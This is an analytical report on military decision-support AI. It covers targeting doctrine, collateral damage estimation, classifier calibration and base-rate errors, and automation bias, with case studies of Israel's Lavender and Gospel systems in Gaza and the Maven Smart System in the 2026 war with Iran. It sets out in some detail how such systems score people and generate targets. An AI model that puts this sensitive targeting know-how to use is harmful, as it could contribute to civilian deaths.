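# Testing and human judgement for military decision-support AI before deployment

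## What military decision-support AI does and what has to be estimated before it is used

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a person recommendations or estimates, but does not itself apply force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, well before the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI), when they relied on complex decision trees. Developers now increasingly train them on large volumes of data, from which the software extracts patterns that no one wrote as rules.

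Governments and vendors have proposed using decision-support AI to map friendly and enemy forces, spot odd ship movements, plan resupply, choose artillery targets, and forecast unrest or the outcome of a battle (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, 2024). *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that the software could help with almost any recurring decision that involves a lot of mixed data. Most of the dispute is about targeting. Israel has used the systems Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza, and the United States has reportedly used the Maven Smart System extensively in its 2026 war with Iran, as Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* A person still makes the formal decision to strike, but how far they can rely on the software depends on how often it is wrong, and someone has to find that out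 before the strike.

### One target through the targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out American doctrine, divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the damage. Targets that appear at short notice go through a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A hypothetical case shows where software is used in targeting. An armed force is looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher that has been firing from the edge of a town.

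In the "find" stage, a drone films the area for hours, and an image-recognition model scans the footage and marks one truck parked beside a warehouse. This saves an analyst from watching all the footage, but it also means nobody may ever look at the vehicles the model left unmarked.

At the identification step, American doctrine calls for "positive identification", which analysts reach by observing the target's characteristics. Here, software combines the drone image with intercepted calls and the truck's recent movements, and displays "rocket launcher, 87 per cent".

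The software *prioritises* the truck, ranking it third on a list of forty candidates. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an illustrative list in which each entry comes with confidence levels, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm.

*Estimate civilian harm.* A collateral damage estimate is a forecast of the civilian deaths and damage a strike would cause. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out a five-level procedure. At level 1, the analyst draws a zone around the target wide enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where restrictions on the weapon and its fuse allow a smaller zone. At levels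 1 to 3, an unprotected person standing in the open beyond the edge of the zone has less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. The analyst forecasts a number of casualties only at level 5, using population density tables. If that number exceeds a ceiling in the rules of engagement, the decision goes to a higher authority. (The Joint Chiefs have since replaced the 2015 edition; a training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites one from July 2024.) For the truck by the warehouse, the estimate is two civilian casualties.

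To match a weapon to the target, the software pairs the available aircraft with munitions and offers the commander several possible plans, called courses of action. When the truck's engine starts, an analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead. The one munition they carry has a larger blast radius, so the casualty forecast rises. Rosen and Anderson-Samways build their illustration around the same events because they force the commander and the legal adviser to weigh the target's escape against greater harm to civilians.

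The commander can approve the draft target list, approve it with changes, or reject it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out basing this decision on a numerical process alone or on the casualty estimate alone.

In the assessment step, software compares images from before and after the strike and helps analysts judge what the weapon hit. A mistake at this step can hide earlier ones, because anyone checking the forecasts later would compare them with this assessment.

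Errors at one stage of the cycle also affect later stages. The first question in the American procedure for estimating civilian harm is whether someone has positively identified the target, and the analyst who makes the estimate is not mainly responsible for answering it. If the truck actually belongs to a vegetable wholesaler, its driver is a civilian who is not counted in the forecast of two casualties. In a footnote to the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff report that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

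### The line between decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Wood and colleagues' examples range from anti-radar missiles, which have existed for decades, to Ukrainian drones that can complete an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator. The image-recognition model that marked the truck could be used in a decision-support system to alert an analyst or in an autonomous weapon to steer a missile. The two systems differ in whether a person must act between the model's output and the use of force.

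People disagree about where decision support ends and autonomous weapons begin. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two technologies by how they function, how they affect the decision to use force and how much of the targeting cycle they cover. Some products are also hard to classify. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of a language-model assistant that analyses intelligence, drafts courses of action and sends commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. If such an assistant could order an armed drone to strike with no person in between, it would no longer be decision support.

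The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support software matters in practice because it affects which rules apply. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

An officer might receive a ranked list of sixty targets and approve each after ten seconds. This is still decision support by the definition above, because no strike happens without the officer's action. But in ten seconds the officer can do little more than check that an image shows a truck and that the coordinates avoid protected sites. There is no time to listen to the intercepted calls or find out why a target's score is 87 and not 60. If the officer approves all sixty, the strikes are the same ones an autonomous weapon would have carried out using the same model and list.

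There are still reasons to keep the two categories apart: the officer can stop, superiors can order a slower pace, and a court can ask who gave the approval. The length of the last step also doesn't settle much by itself. Ten seconds may be ample for a building that analysts have studied for a month, while an hour may be too little for a name that only the software has examined. But the hard case does show that the label "decision support" guarantees nothing about the quality of the decision. Wood and colleagues go further and see a danger here that is less acute with autonomous weapons. Software that processes intelligence takes over analytical work, while software that nominates targets lets people hand over the choice of who might die. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the related point that the system has already narrowed the options before the person sees them.

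### Three kinds of estimate

Everything the software displayed about the truck was an uncertain estimate. The "87 per cent" was a confidence score from classification, which sorts an object or person into a category. A model can produce such a score even if it does not match how often such classifications are correct. People then choose a cut-off score above which they treat a truck as a launcher. Lowering the cut-off finds more launchers but also puts more trucks that are not launchers on the list.

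The forecast of two casualties has different weaknesses, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge several of them. Their 2015 procedure assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not account for pedestrians and passing cars whose presence cannot be predicted, or for secondary explosions, which matter a good deal when the target is a truck full of rockets. When time is short, aircrew or forward observers may make the estimate on the spot, usually by voice, which the Joint Chiefs class as a degraded method with greater risk. Software might close some of these gaps. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, proposes tools that monitor the target area and raise an alert when people enter it or when the scene no longer matches the estimate.

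Ranked courses of action are the hardest to check because a ranking depends on forecasts of what each plan would achieve, and so partly on what the enemy will do. Probasco and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, which is reliable only about a week ahead even though the weather follows well-understood physical laws and has been measured in enormous detail. Human choices in war follow no such laws, and an opponent has reason to hide them. Some of the uncertainty would remain however much data was collected, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin reveal its odds but not the next result. The forecasts are also hard to test because a force carries out one plan and never sees how the rejected ones would have gone. Probasco and colleagues cite a literature review that found that few tactical or operational models, other than those built on physics, had ever been adequately validated.

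### The testers' estimate of the error rate

Validation here means measuring how often a system's outputs are wrong in conditions like those in which it will be used. The 87 per cent on the screen is the system's estimate of the chance that one truck is a launcher. To check such estimates, testers measure how many of all the vehicles the system has marked at about 87 per cent turned out to be launchers. If 87 in every 100 did, the system has good calibration, meaning that its stated confidence matches the actual frequency. If only 50 did, the officer should read "87" as an even chance. The screen doesn't show which is the case, so nobody can interpret the system's estimate without the testers' figure.

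A test result also depends on where the test took place. Suppose a district contains 10,000 trucks, 100 of which carry launchers. The software marks 90 of those 100 and mistakenly marks 1 per cent of the other 9,900, or 99 trucks. So 90 of the 189 marked trucks, or 48 per cent, carry launchers. The force then moves to a district where only 10 of 10,000 trucks carry launchers. At the same rates, the software marks 9 of them and about 100 other trucks, so only 8 per cent of the marked trucks carry launchers. A display that correctly gave a marked truck a 48 per cent chance of carrying a launcher in the first district would overstate that chance almost sixfold in the second.

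This is an instance of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. Things can also look different from one place to another. Probasco and colleagues cite research on finding flooded buildings in overhead images, where a model trained on Houston would not necessarily work on Russian or German landscapes. In war, the enemy causes some of the shift on purpose by hiding vehicles, building decoys or, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, feeding false signals to the sensors.

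Armed forces test decision-support AI in two ways. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check the system against its specification. For example, it might check whether a model detects launchers in a stored set of images as often as the contract requires. Operational testing puts real users in realistic conditions to learn whether the system works for its mission, and a system that passed developmental testing can still fail here. An operational test of the launcher software would have a targeting team use it at night, with poor video, decoys and a commander pressing for an answer.

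The American record on collateral damage estimates suggests that a method can be used for a long time with little validation. *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article, described the formal process as rigorous but found that no one had ever calibrated it against real outcomes. It cited a March 2017 air strike in Mosul in which, as the American military later found, 105 civilians died. The military had not known that civilians were there. The Department of Defense calls its process rigorous and, according to Defense Daily, says it routinely updates the method with weapons and strike analysis. This answers only part of the criticism. Better weapons data improves the radius of the zone around a target, but calibration requires comparing forecast deaths with actual ones. The article also argued that American counts after strikes tended to be too low, partly because observers could not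 see bodies under rubble, and a forecast checked against an undercount will look more accurate than it is.

### When a person checks the machine

Testing the software alone does not show how the officer will respond to its output. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation. An analyst who overlooks a second launcher because the software did not mark it makes an error of omission, and an officer who approves the strike on the wholesaler's truck makes an error of commission. Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, means rejecting a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when the officer dismisses a correct alert that people have just entered the warehouse.

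More accurate software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues report a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In an invented example, software is wrong about 10 targets in 100 and a wary reviewer catches half of the mistakes, leaving 5. If an improved version is wrong about 6 but the reviewer has stopped looking, all 6 remain. The error rate that matters is therefore that of the person and the software together, and Probasco and colleagues recommend assessing the two as a single system.

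There are two competing standards for what the person should contribute. Under United States policy, people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, but they need not approve every engagement. A commander might meet this standard by studying the test results and limiting the area, the hours and the type of target in advance. Many states and campaign groups prefer "meaningful human control", a stronger and disputed standard under which a person must understand what the system does and be able to change it. The officer with sixty targets and ten seconds for each would probably fail that standard. Whether the officer met the American one would depend on what people had done earlier and on what "appropriate" means in the circumstances.

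One question still in dispute is how much evidence is enough before use. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set conditions for each deployment, and units to renew their certification often because the environment keeps changing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for more testing, including in scenarios with time pressure and a risk of escalation. Neither proposal gives an error rate above which a force should not use the system. But delay also carries risk, since an enemy launcher may fire again during testing, and human analysts misidentify targets too. It is therefore useful to compare the new system with the staff it would assist, which requires an error rate for both.

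The other question is what makes a person's approval a real decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that operators carefully review every machine-generated target at each stage and that one named individual be accountable for each engagement. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them, human judgement may turn into procedure. But careful review takes time, and armed forces buy these systems largely to save time. Even an officer with enough time needs access to the evidence behind the score, the authority to refuse, and some knowledge of how often a score of "87 per cent" has been wrong.

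## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas, the group that governed the Gaza Strip, killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths in the war that followed, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). An unusual amount is public about two decision-support systems the Israeli military used in this war, because people who worked with them talked to journalists. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender scores people.

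Most of what is known about Lavender comes from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 investigation for The Washington Post, which drew on documents and more than a dozen people, supports some parts of that account and complicates others. Abraham has since made a film with Rachel Szor, *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It uses testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Nearly all the witnesses are anonymous, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the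 military gives them access to its systems.

### From surveillance data to a strike

The Gospel draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and it gives analysts the coordinates of possible targets. The Washington Post reports that one of these algorithms searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. According to a former officer, the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a list of places and people to strike. Human Rights Watch (2024), citing media reports, says that besides tunnels and launchers, the list includes the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population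 into putting pressure on Hamas.

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, developed Lavender, which uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), says these data include phone locations, video footage, payments and family relations. Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, engineers start with a list of people whom the military already considers militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, meaning they could be civilians or undiscovered militants. The algorithm identifies features the known militants share and scores everyone else from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble those militants. Reported features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phone or address. Officers then choose a threshold, and anyone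 who scores above it becomes a potential target.

Human Rights Watch infers the method from a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science at Unit 8200, about a tool that was either Lavender or closely related to it. It argues that the technique is unfit for identifying lawful targets. Whether or not that is right, such scores are hard to calibrate, because engineers would need to know how many fighters are among the unlabelled people, which is roughly what they built the tool to find out.

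The starting list also determines what the software looks for. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and put civil defence workers into the training data. Software trained on the phone habits of these workers will tend to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

A change in policy made Lavender important. In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after officers had cross-checked the evidence against each one. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and had no list of them until Lavender produced one. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. A senior officer, B., said the number changed constantly with the threshold for counting someone as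 an operative, and that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. When the definition of an operative was broad, the list included police officers and civil defence staff.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found it right in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. According to the sources, officers only had to check that a junior target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch Lavender's mistakes only when the person wrongly marked was a woman. B. could do it by listening to a voice, spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like only a stamp of approval. At that speed, one officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

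After a name was approved, tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when the marked person entered the family home. One source had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The army still examined collateral damage, but two sources said that in the first weeks it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Three said it used unguided bombs on these targets to save more expensive ones.

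### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) calls it "completely false" that Lavender and the Gospel select targets autonomously or that it uses them in breach of international law. In its account, last updated in October 2026, a trained analyst always identifies the target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after weighing the military advantage and expected civilian harm of that attack. The IDF says that the Gospel only suggests objects for an analyst to examine, and that Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence. Being listed in Lavender, it says, is not enough to make someone a target. It adds that the tools make the analysts' work more precise.

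Part of the disagreement arises because the IDF describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's sources describe what they did in particular weeks. Both accounts could be accurate. A written duty to examine each name independently does not show that anyone had time to do so, and six officers' accounts cannot establish what happened across a whole army. The IDF's denial of autonomy also partly misses the sources' criticism, because they say that a person approved each target but that the approval was a formality.

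The two accounts are harder to reconcile on whether the IDF uses AI to predict who is a terrorist. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in the 2023 lecture, the officer from Unit 8200 described a system that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to Abraham, adding that people make the final decisions. The lecture may concern a different tool, or the army may have stopped using it in that way. In its account, the IDF neither explains the difference nor gives an error rate for either system. It says only that neither system may be the sole basis for a target, however accurate it is.

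### Review time and accepted error

Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, although the 20-second figure is the most repeated detail of the story. They read Dwoskin's investigation as showing that the use of Lavender reflected Israel's rules of engagement, meaning the confidence levels that commanders accepted.

Dwoskin's article supports that reading only in part. The Washington Post reports that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours, so approval in seconds was not universal. Before the war, though, analysts needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and at its outset they needed only one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another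 source confirmed that at certain times the only check was that the target was male, which is close to what B. had described.

The evidence about accepted error is more direct. In B.'s account, the threshold went down on slow days, and commanders accepted more mistakes to get more targets. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israel routinely ran its systems at a confidence as low as 80 per cent, and described a 20-second review for targets the AI had identified. One of Abraham's sources defended accepting errors, saying that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant, so one accepted the software's margin of error and the civilian deaths that came with it.

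The two explanations have different remedies. If officers had too little time, the army could give them more. But if commanders had already decided that one wrong name in ten was acceptable, a conscientious officer with an hour to spare would have been working against the policy. In Abraham's account, accepting that error rate led to the lack of time, because the army dropped the independent review once the sample had shown 90 per cent accuracy, a decision that relied heavily on one sample.

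### What the sample could establish

Two calculations help here. Both are illustrations with assumed numbers, not estimates of what happened in Gaza.

Suppose that 30,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 are fighters. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 27,000 fighters and, because the other group is so large, 9,700 people who are not fighters. Of the 36,700 people flagged, about 26 per cent are not fighters.

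This classifier is "90 per cent accurate" in the sense that it finds 90 per cent of the fighters. The staff in Gaza drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already selected, so their figure is instead the share of selected people who were correctly identified. In the illustration, that share is only 74 per cent. For it to reach 90 per cent, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.3 per cent of the people who are not fighters. If the sample was properly random, the reported figure already reflects the base rate, and subtracting another 26 per cent for it would be a mistake.

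The base rate matters again when someone moves the threshold. If a lower threshold catches 95 per cent of the fighters and flags 2 per cent of the others, the list now holds 28,500 fighters and 19,400 other people, so about 41 per cent are not fighters. Among the 11,200 people added by the change, the share is about 87 per cent. A sample taken at the first threshold would not reveal this. According to B., the army did move the threshold, and no public report says whether anyone drew a new sample when it did.

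The second calculation estimates sampling error. The sample size is given only as "several hundred", but if the staff checked 300 names and found 270 correct, the standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from about 87 to 93 per cent. For 37,000 names, that is between about 2,400 and 5,000 people marked in error. A sample of 900 would narrow the range to about 3,000 to 4,400.

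If staff chose the names at random and judged them correctly, a check of a few hundred could rule out the possibility that half the list was wrong and give commanders a fair idea of how many errors they were accepting at that threshold in that week. A source told Abraham that the army did treat mistakes statistically. The interval doesn't account for errors staff made in judging the names.

Intelligence staff decided what counted as correct, and they worked for the organisation that wanted to use the list. No public account describes the evidence they used. If they looked at the same intercepted calls and contacts that had produced the score, they may have repeated the software's errors. It is also unclear what they were checking for. Abraham writes at one point that the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas", and at another that the remaining 10 per cent were not members of its military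 wing. These tests differ because Hamas ran a government, and a clerk or an ambulance driver on its payroll is affiliated with it without being a fighter. One source asked whether the term covered people who helped Hamas without a salary, or who had left it.

If 30 of the 270 names judged correct belonged to civil employees whom the checkers had counted as operatives, the share of actual fighters would be 80 per cent. About 7,400 names on a list of 37,000 would then be wrong, which is well outside the interval. A larger sample checked the same way would not reveal this error.

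*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. Whoever defined "Hamas operative" had settled the legal question before the checking began, and the staff's sample tested only the classification of individuals. Even when a name was correctly classified, the staff could not tell from a list whether the right person would be at the right address on the night of the strike. B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home with his family.

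War also changes how well the features distinguish militants from civilians. Frequent changes of phone and address may set militants apart in peacetime, but after the evacuation orders and power cuts, a great many civilians were changing theirs too. This is the distribution shift described earlier, and the army's own operations caused much of it. An error rate measured in the second week of the war would need to be measured again in the sixth.

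The sample also didn't cover the civilians near the target. A soldier told The Washington Post about a program that estimated how full buildings were before a campaign against about 50 of them in northern Gaza. It counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people were in the district, and divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the display turned green and the case could go to a commander. The method missed phones with dead batteries and children without phones. It also applied a district's average to a single house, which could be empty or have three families sheltering in it even if the average was right.

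Nobody has published the error rate of analysts working in the old way. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before, which is a serious point because grief and anger affect human targeting. Dwoskin's sources mention an audit that found a language-processing tool, separate from Lavender, less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon to mean a bomb, for example, and the software could not tell which one a caller meant. Lavender certainly produced more targets than people would have, but neither piece of evidence settles whether it made more mistakes per target.

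### Accurate targets and the loss of restraint

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, two Israeli legal scholars, make an argument that would hold even if every name on the list were right. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) starts from the structure of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. This law forbids some attacks, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, and permits others, but it never obliges an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have usually struck far fewer targets than the law allows, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and often because they could not find and process targets fast enough.

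Decision-support systems remove much of that last limit. According to The Washington Post, former Israeli chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the new system produced 100 a day. The new rate is 730 times the old one. This brings what an army can do closer to the most that the law allows. Shereshevsky expects the effect to be worst where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical restraint are weakest there.

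Accuracy does not solve this, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose every target is genuine and each strike kills three civilians, which the commander reasonably judges proportionate to the military gain. An army that strikes 100 targets a year kills 300 civilians. An army that strikes 50 targets a day, or 18,250 a year, kills 54,750. If better intelligence halved the deaths per strike, the total would still be over 27,000. Each attack passes the legal test of proportionality, which compares the expected civilian harm of that attack with its expected military advantage and does not consider the total harm across attacks.

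Supporters of the technology expect the opposite. The IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, minimised collateral damage. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argued that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer its casualties. That might be true of a war with a fixed number of military targets. In Gaza, however, the target list grew as the threshold and the definition of an operative changed, and the war was already in its fourteenth month when his remark appeared.

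Shereshevsky and Shany consider several responses. One, which Shereshevsky describes, is a stricter rule of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed limit. Alternatively, it could permit these strikes only against high-value targets, which would have excluded most of the people on Lavender's list. Shereshevsky admits that a high-value target would be difficult to define. A defending force might also respond to a stricter rule by placing even more of its fighters and equipment among civilians, since each civilian nearby would offer more protection.

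A fixed limit on expected harm works only if the forecast is sound. An army that estimates occupancy from phone signals could keep its forecasts under the limit while causing more harm than the limit allows. The rule would also need a test for when a strike has relied on such a system. The IDF already says that analysts identify its targets and that Lavender is a database, so it could argue that the stricter rule never applied. A limit on all strikes, however the targets were identified, would avoid that dispute, though states would presumably be even less willing to accept it.

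It is an open question, as Shereshevsky says, whether Gaza would have suffered less destruction without the systems, but Ben Daniel is sure it would have. About 48 hours into the war, according to a later Israeli press account, chief of staff Herzi Halevi told the cabinet that the air force had hit 1,500 targets. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By day 35, the army reported that it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Two people familiar with the operation told Dwoskin that AI had refilled the target bank when it ran low, which let the campaign continue without interruption.

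This is good evidence that a shortage of targets was a real constraint and that software eased it, but weaker evidence that the constraint would have held without the software. In the same account, Netanyahu told Halevi that he didn't care about targets and wanted the army to bring down buildings. His government might have told officers to approve targets on thinner evidence, or to bomb whole areas without naming any targets. People, not software, had also decided to treat every junior member as a target, to strike them at home and to accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each. On the other hand, the list of approved targets may have made the bombing easier to order, as Ben Daniel argues, because pilots, lawyers and commanders could each treat a strike as a separate and lawful decision. An order to flatten a district at random would have been harder to present that way.

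One could learn more from the military's own records by comparing strikes that began with a software recommendation to those that began with an analyst. The records may not allow this comparison. Former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, although an individual analyst could view the information behind a prediction.

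## The Maven Smart System in the 2026 war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the technology company Palantir, is the American military's main software for planning strikes. It is named after Project Maven, the programme through which the Pentagon began bringing AI into its operations in 2017. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders used Maven to plan attacks on thousands of sites. On the first morning of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The American military's preliminary inquiry found that the missile was American. Critics at first blamed AI. Most later reporting points to an old database entry that people failed to check or correct, though Maven's role is still disputed.

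### How Maven produces a target list

Maven's computer-vision models search satellite and drone images for possible targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that the software combines the results with radar signals, intercepted communications and other data in a single picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven then identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

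Targets also come from older records. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of potential enemy locations, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Each location has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. While commanders were planning the war, Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. A list produced this way can include both objects that a model found in last week's images and buildings that an analyst described ten years ago.

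By 2026 Maven also used Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the model's use. Accounts differ on how much Claude did. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that it quickly scans and summarises relevant documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that it helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but "does not directly create targets". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise targets.

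These descriptions may be compatible, since a summary of the files on a thousand sites will influence their ranking even if the model selects none of them. But summarising and ranking need different tests. A summary can leave out a crucial sentence or invent one, so testers would compare it with the original documents. To test a ranking, they would need to know which targets mattered most, which is much harder to establish.

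### Evidence from before the war

The best-known result for Maven comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Kahn and colleagues recount that the corps, with 20 people using Maven, performed about as well as the cell of more than 2,000 people that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two teams handled similar numbers of targets, each person using Maven handled about a hundred times as many as each person in the older cell.

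That is a large gain in efficiency, but the comparison includes no error rate for either team and no account of what the other 1,980 people did. Some of their work was presumably copying and passing on messages, which software does better, but some of them may have known a district well enough to notice that a building had changed hands.

An earlier set of American strikes also provided some evidence from combat. The military said it had used computer vision to identify possible threats in those strikes. According to Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm, up to three civilians reportedly died, and the Pentagon later admitted one death. Airwars identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and believes this is the first time any military has acknowledged civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes. One admitted death is not enough to calculate an error rate,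 and it could have resulted from a misread image or from a strike on a correctly identified target with a bystander nearby.

### A thousand targets in a day

Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, more than double the tempo of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By the Pentagon's count, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

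Forces often hit one target several times, so strikes outnumber targets. The Israeli military told The Washington Post that it had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. At that ratio, 13,000 American strikes would mean about 7,400 targets.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that figure does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared much of the list in advance. The Israeli military says that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. Together they had hit nearly 9,000 targets by 11 March, so even 10,000 hours of preparation would average little more than an hour per target.

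The Washington Post reports that planners added hundreds of target locations in the last weeks before the war. Three people familiar with American vetting said older targets may not have been rechecked, given the speed and scale of the operation. One person said the volume of data could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts who work inside Central Command.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Parents were arriving to collect their children when the attack began. Air Force Times, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Iranian officials have also given a figure of more than 175. According to a senators' letter described in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release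 findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), the higher number would make the attack the American military's worst civilian casualty incident since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a fence or wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times found that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, and someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

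Video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base on the same day. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and fragments in photographs were consistent with that missile, as Just Security notes. The damage to the school looked like that of a precision weapon, which suggests that the missile hit its intended target and that the planners were mistaken about what the building was.

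In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA had passed Central Command a record labelling the school building as a military target, and that officers there had used it to create the coordinates. One source told The Washington Post that the record described the building as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area and was unsure whether planners had confused it with the school.

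One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry in the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

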